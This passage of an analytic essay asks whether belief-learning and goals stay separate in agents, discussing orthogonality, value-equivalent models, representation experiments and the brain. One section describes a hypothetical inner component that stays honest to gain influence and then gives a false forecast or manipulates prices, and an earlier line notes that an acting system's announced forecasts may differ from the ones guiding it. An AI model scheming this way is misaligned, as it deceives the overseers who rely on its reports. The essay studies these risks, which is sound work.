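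Bellot and colleagues calculate how far such data narrow the possibilities. In this case, the system could believe that the first treatment's success rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than the second's to 80 points higher. This range rules out some world models but neither choice. In other cases, their formulas rule out a choice, especially when the new conditions were already common in the original data.

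### Looking beyond the choices

One remedy is to get the agent's predictions separately from its choices. The decision theorist Robert Nau thinks that probabilities make sense only as something people report, since choices can't reveal them. We could ask the surgeon what he thinks his wife's chances are. He might lie, but we could check his forecasts against the outcomes of many operations on strangers.

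Paying for accuracy doesn't avoid the problem, because, as Baccelli points out, state-dependent utility affects scoring rules too. Suppose we pay the husband one euro minus the squared error of his forecast $q$ that his wife will live. He believes that her chance is one half and would value money half as much without her, so he maximises

$$\tfrac12\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)+\tfrac14\big(1-q^2\big),$$

which is highest at $q=2/3$. This is the same wrong answer that he gave through his bets. A program trained to forecast frost is easier to interpret, since its output is a probability and it may not value anything. But if the same system also acts, its announced forecasts may differ from the ones that guide its actions.

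Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that if an agent always chooses optimally, watching it across a wide enough range of environments removes much of the ambiguity about its reward. They add that this may not work when we don't know how the agent plans. For example, a man who wants to lose and is good at losing could lose every tournament he enters, so watching more tournaments might not show whether he wants to lose or just plays badly.

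It helps even more if the observer can set the goal. In the lift button example, we could infer how often the button works only because we had given the agent its goal and assumed it was competent. This method is practical for a machine that accepts instructions, but less useful for finding out what a machine would pursue without them.

Finally, an observer can look inside the agent. The landlord who knew only when the furnace started couldn't separate the thermostat's warming rate from its target temperature. An engineer can open the thermostat and find one number that changes after each morning's measurement and another that changes only when the tenant turns the dial. We can reasonably call the first a belief and the second a goal because of what changes them. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs don't rule out this kind of evidence, since they cover an observer who knows only the policy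 and the environment. Bellot and colleagues similarly take their results as a reason to design systems with known world models, or to find ways to infer those models.

### What happens when the agent learns

Watching the woman with the umbrella learn doesn't tell us which description is right. Suppose she hears a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. The odds of rain rise from 1:1 to 3:1 under the first description, and from 2:1 to 6:1 under the second. Taking the umbrella is then worth 2.4 times as much as leaving it at home under both descriptions, so they still predict the same choices. They differ in the prior and the utilities, but they agree on the update rule and the strength of the evidence, since the forecast triples the odds under both.

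The two descriptions of the traveller differ in more than the prior. Under the first, setting off to the left reveals nothing about the world, while under the second it lowers the probability of Left World from a half to a quarter. The description we choose therefore affects what we think the traveller has learned.

These ambiguities all concern what an observer can infer about an agent that acts on its preferences, so they don't show that learning requires preferences. Solomonoff's predictor has no utilities that we could exchange for its probabilities, and we can read its forecasts directly. Somebody who writes a program with one table for probabilities and another for utilities also knows which is which because they built the tables separately, even if nobody could work it out from the program's choices. But an engineer who trains a neural network knows its loss and its update rule, and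 still may not know which of its weights, if any, store a belief and which store a goal.

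## Do learning and goals stay separate in agents with limited computing power?

A theorist can replace AIXI's goal without changing anything else, but AIXI needs unlimited computing power. A robot or an animal has to use its limited computing power sparingly, and one way to do so is to learn only what its present goal requires. The orthogonality thesis has two forms, and neither quite implies that intelligence and goals stay separate in such agents, although people sometimes read it that way.

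### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* (2025), a reference article on an AI safety forum, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, there could be an agent of any level of intelligence that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or defective in any way that the goal itself doesn't require.

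Yudkowsky supports the strong form by imagining aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips each plan would produce and choosing a plan that would produce many. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer it just as well. The thesis doesn't cover goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

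The weak form implies very little about learning. It is weaker than separation in design because it would be true even if every goal needed a different kind of agent, built by a different method. Yudkowsky accepts that some designs suit only some goals. For example, a computable version of AIXI can only have goals about its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world. Under the strong form, no achievable goal is unusually hard to build an intelligent agent around, so this form is closer to separation in design. Neither form implies separation in use, since a machine could be very good at making paperclips and have no way of switching to staples.

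The people in the alien example have separation in use, though. They learned what they know while they wanted other things, and they now use it to make paperclips. An agent that had only ever wanted paperclips might not have learned as much. Yudkowsky replies that it would study electromagnetism because the knowledge would lead to more paperclips, which is also why we would advise it to. This is a good answer for an agent that already knows enough to see the connection, but a new learner doesn't.

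### Why efficient agents specialise

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge argues that keeping learning and goals separate while an agent is running takes too much computing power for us to expect it by default. The most flexible agent has a world model, a planner and a reward function, and an engineer can replace any of them without changing the others. But the agent has to plan every action from scratch.

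A courier who can take any of three turnings at each of the next 12 junctions has 531,441 possible routes. Good planning methods avoid comparing them all, but remembering "turn left at the fountain" still takes much less computation. Researchers call a reinforcement learner *model-based* if it plans with a world model, and *model-free* if it stores ready-made actions or estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A courier who remembers only the turnings is like the thermostat with a table of starting times, and must learn new ones if the depot moves.

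A learner can save even more by recording only what its reward depends on. A courier paid only for deliveries might not notice the library. Millidge points out that the learner then lacks any unrecorded information that a new goal requires. A fully flexible agent has to gather and keep information for goals it may never have, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for its present goal. Millidge therefore expects real systems to fall at various points between complete flexibility and complete specialisation.

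Millidge calls this a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem averages over problems that mostly have no pattern to find, so it gives the argument little support. The results on reward-free exploration are better evidence because they show that preparing for every possible reward can take many more episodes than preparing for one.

Commenters on the post replied that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. One wrote that intelligence and goals "need not be confounded", which can be true even if they are confounded in most of the systems people build. This reply is correct, and Millidge's argument doesn't refute even the strong form of the thesis, because an efficient paperclip machine and an efficient staple machine could each be highly specialised and equally easy to build. The argument does count against assuming that someone can simply swap a capable agent's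 goal for another.

Another commenter suggested that foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, including most goals a person might have. If so, they have separation in use over a very wide but limited range of goals.

### Models that fit one goal

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a model-based agent with limited capacity should fit its model to its intended use, rather than build a neutral map of its surroundings that would serve any goal.

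Planners often evaluate a policy $\pi$ by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update:

$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big].$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is the action that the policy chooses, $r$ is the immediate reward, $S'$ is the next state, $v$ gives the estimated value of each state, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$, if this calculation has the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets.

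For example, suppose a robot in a lobby calls a lift that takes it to a red office with probability 0.5, a blue office with probability 0.3 and the basement with probability 0.2. Either office is worth 10 and the basement is worth nothing. With no immediate reward and $\gamma=0.9$, calling the lift is worth $0.9\times8=7.2$. A model in which the lift goes to the blue office with probability 0.8 and never to the red one also gives 7.2, so the robot loses nothing by believing this false model. But if its owner later wants it to reach only the red office, calling the lift is worth 4.5, while the model gives zero.

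A model that gave the right value for both goals would have to be true. The second goal fixes the probability of the red office at 0.5, the first then fixes the probability of the blue office at 0.3, and that leaves 0.2 for the basement. Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. They give an upper bound on the number of dimensions in which a model can vary, which starts at 400 for a building with 10 rooms and 4 possible moves from each. If the policies together cover every move, each independent function lowers the bound by 40, and after ten functions only the true model is left. A single goal can supply several of these functions, because each policy has its own values. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate world model, and it suggests why an agent with a narrow goal needn't contain one.

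Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on three small tasks: finding a way through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. They collected data from random actions, then trained some models to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to be value equivalent. Agents that planned with the value-equivalent models generally did better, especially when the models had little capacity. Both kinds of model learned from the same data, so the advantage came from training the value-equivalent models for their intended use.

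MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and video games, has a model of this kind. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) explains that MuZero trains its model to predict only future rewards, values and actions, not what the board or screen will look like. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the ability to ignore parts of the environment as an advantage over classical methods, which may spend effort on details irrelevant to the task.

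The disadvantage appears when the agent considers behaving differently. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly, which limits how much planning can improve its play. MuZero partly compensates by steering its search towards actions its current policy already favours, where the model is more accurate. So an agent can plan with a world model and still lack separation in use. The forward-backward robot comes close to the opposite case.

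### What trained agents keep

Recent experiments have examined what information trained networks retain. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained networks to summarise small images. In the most important test, a patch in one corner switched on or off at random, and an action earned a reward if it matched the patch. Pendharkar then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the network's summary whether the patch was on. Guessing would be right half the time.

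Networks that learned to reconstruct the whole image kept both the patch and features that had no effect on the reward. Networks trained partly to predict the reward kept the patch perfectly but not the irrelevant features, as Millidge would expect. Surprisingly, networks that learned to predict their own future summaries, without any reward, lost the patch, and the classifier was right only about 51% of the time. The patch was random and so couldn't be predicted, which meant that recording it wouldn't have reduced their loss. Training without a reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner keeps what it will need for later goals.

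When Pendharkar made the summaries 64 times as long, the classifier's accuracy rose only from 51% to 56%, so limited capacity wasn't the cause either. Adding reward labels to 2% of the training steps raised accuracy to 77%. The images were small and artificial, and the networks only summarised them and did not choose the actions, which were random. The experiment therefore shows how a loss can lead a network to discard information, but not how often this happens in complete agents.

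The information an agent keeps also depends on how it learns from the reward. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two almost identical networks to solve the same maze. One used DQN, a form of Q-learning, which estimates the reward each action will bring. The other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Both networks solved the maze, but the DQN network came to represent places similarly if they had equivalent positions in the maze's structure, while the PPO network did so if they called for the same move.

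A third method, which estimates rewards like DQN but collects its data like PPO, showed the same pattern as DQN. This is good evidence that the training objective caused the difference. Halvagal and colleagues also found that, in some Atari games, methods that captured the structure of the environment transferred better to new tasks. However, PPO may still have kept some of the distinctions it made less prominent, since similar representations needn't be identical.

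An agent can also fail to learn things that do matter to its reward. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) gave agents simple machines with hidden states that they could partly control, and tested whether each agent's network had recorded the true state. In one class of machine, no input leads from two different states to the same one, so an agent that has lost track of the state can't use an input to reset the machine. On 86 of 103 such machines, the network failed the test. Most of these agents also earned little reward, but a few did well without recording the state. So an agent that earns high reward has usually learned the hidden state, but not always.

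The practical risk, according to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), is that by the time a new objective makes a fact useful, the agent may no longer have access to the experience needed to learn it. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the agent other things to learn. The paper cites Horde, a system that learned many predictions at once on a moving robot, without any task reward. This extra learning makes the agent more flexible, but it uses some of the computing power that specialisation would have saved.

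### The case for obliqueness

The objections so far concern information that an agent never acquires or doesn't keep. A more radical objection is that even a very capable agent doesn't divide into beliefs and values. According to the *obliqueness thesis*, becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, but not so much that all intelligent agents end up wanting the same things. The thesis contradicts the strong form of orthogonality, though not necessarily the weak one.

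One argument for obliqueness is that real agents have far too little computing power for exact Bayesian reasoning and exact maximisation of expected utility, so their goals can be inconsistent. A simple agent may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and a trader could take its money by charging for one swap after another. More intelligent agents should tend to remove such inconsistencies, so how consistent a goal is depends partly on intelligence. This is true, but consistency restricts the form of a goal much more than its content, because an agent can want paperclips just as consistently as it can want staples.

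Some goals may also be easier to build in than others. If an agent's world model already contains the concept of a paperclip, a programmer might need only 20 bits to point to it, whereas a goal involving something the agent never represents might take 1,000 bits. We should then expect some combinations of mind and goal to be more common. But a defender of the strong form can accept this, because making some goals easier to build in doesn't make the others harder than they would have been anyway.

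#### Thinking longer about the same facts

The most technical argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, until you calculate the millionth digit of π, one in ten is a sensible estimate of the probability that it is 7, even though the answer is already fixed.

Logical induction produces such estimates from a market. Computer programs trade bets on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. A separate program keeps proving theorems, which settle some of the bets. Traders that use good patterns make money and gain influence over the prices, so a pattern can affect the prices long before there is a proof. In the long run the prices become consistent with one another. The method is computable, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, but it is far too slow for practical use.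 Its prices are also the results of a calculation, so the traders can bet on those too, which gives the method a way to reason about itself that Solomonoff's predictor lacks.

Some statements can never be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms. Two logical inductors may settle on different prices for such a statement, as two agents may have different values. But each price changes as the inductor thinks, because it has to fit with other prices. So these prices differ from facts, on which everyone should eventually agree, and from fixed goals, which thinking never alters. If an agent's values were represented in the same way, they would change as it reasoned.

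The best reply is that a programmer doesn't have to represent values that way. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays 100 euros if the millionth digit of π is 7. You might value the ticket at 10 euros now and at either nothing or 100 euros after calculating the digit, but you still want the same thing, money. Similarly, an agent could have a fixed utility function and use logical induction only to estimate the consequences of its actions. So logical induction doesn't rule out keeping learning and goals separate. This doesn't show that evolution or the training of a neural network would produce agents that keep them separate, and many people do seem to find out what they want partly by thinking about it.

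#### When the concepts change

Learning can also change the concepts in which a goal is stated. Suppose a warden promises to protect all the fish in a bay, and then learns that the whales there aren't fish. Whether the promise covers the whales depends on what the warden cared about, which may never have been definite enough to settle the question. *The alignment problem*, a post by Steven Byrnes, calls a severe case of this an ontological crisis. A machine told to do what its owner wants might at first assume that the owner has one consistent set of wishes. Once it learned that people want different things at different times, the meaning of the instruction would no longer be clear.

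This seems to be the strongest argument for obliqueness, because a learner can't avoid the problem just by keeping its goal in a separate file. The words in the file may stay the same while the things they refer to change. An engineer can avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms that learning won't redefine. For example, a thermostat's target is a reading on its own sensor, which would still make sense even if the thermostat learned all of physics. But an agent with such a goal would pursue the reading, not the tenant's warmth. The argument doesn't affect the weak form of orthogonality, since protecting the whales and ignoring them are both possible goals.

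#### Parts with goals of their own

A system that searches through a huge number of programs for good predictors might find one that has its own goal. For example, if a firm gives more influence to whichever forecaster has been most accurate, a forecaster who cares about a coming merger could be honest for years, gain influence, and then give a false forecast about the merger. Similarly, a trader inside a logical inductor might manipulate a price to cause something in the outside world. Even if the designer wrote beliefs and values as separate parts, the system would then have a second set of values inside its beliefs.

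The forecaster would lose influence after the false forecast, and a learner with little computing power can't search enough programs to find many schemers. But the loss of influence could come too late if one decision mattered enough. The argument is a serious but mostly theoretical warning about particular designs, and it doesn't prove that every design would fail this way.

Another argument for obliqueness is that one can change an agent's probabilities and adjust its utilities to compensate, without changing its choices. But an agent could still store the two separately.

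### Learning and steering in the brain

The human brain looks like a good example of obliqueness, since reflection and conversation often change what people say they value. But Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed that the brain separates learning from goals fairly cleanly. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the proposal a "remarkable synthesis" of the research.

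In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, to a learning subsystem. This subsystem has inborn learning rules but is useless to the animal until it has learned something. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and supplies the innate drives. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but can't produce one. The learning subsystem tries out sounds until the brainstem recognises one as good. If the brainstem had a different standard, the same learning rule would produce a different song, so learning and goals are separate in design.

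Three kinds of evidence support the model. Some infancy researchers think the cortex doesn't control a newborn's movements and takes over only gradually. Areas of the cortex that do very different jobs also have a similar structure, which makes sense if one general method learns from different inputs. And some of the brain's fine wiring seems to be random. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, and Byrnes finds it hard to believe that a genome holding less than a gigabyte could specify all their connections. If the wiring is random, the rest of the system has to learn how to use it.

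None of this is conclusive. A baby may start learning in the womb, and experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker think evolution has equipped the cortex with specialised abilities, and others compare the cortex to a network that evolution has already trained. Byrnes mainly argues that the model has helped explain many facts, but supporters of a rival model could say the same about theirs.

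Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, add evidence from recent cell atlases of the mouse brain. The learning regions contain huge numbers of neurons but relatively few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more types for their size, as one would expect if each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuit. Chen and Macosko also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty or itchy. They credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain, so their interpretation isn't independent support, but the atlas data are. Still, a variety of cell types shows that a region is specialised but doesn't show that it sets goals for the rest of the brain.

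Even if Byrnes is right, the division is between a learning method and its objective, and what a person pursues is still partly learned. In Byrnes's example, if Tessa punches you and you mistake her for her twin Jessa, you will become wary of Jessa. An innate drive made the punch painful, but you want to avoid Jessa because you wrongly believe she hit you. Similarly, a child who gets into trouble whenever an adult catches them lying could learn to dislike either lying or getting caught, since the same drive and history are compatible with either goal.

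Byrnes also thinks that a learner may need innate curiosity to become highly intelligent, though we could probably switch it off later. This is a problem for the strong form of orthogonality if we apply it to learners as well as to finished minds. A mature agent that wanted only paperclips could see why it should study physics, but an agent that began with no other drive might never learn enough to make paperclips.

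The steering subsystem also changes with experience. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and one in rats that increases the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Byrnes doesn't count these changes as learning from scratch, because each circuit adjusts perhaps a single number for a single purpose. But the thermostat also stores only one number, so if it counts as a learner, the mouse's circuit does too, and in that case learning changes what the mouse wants.
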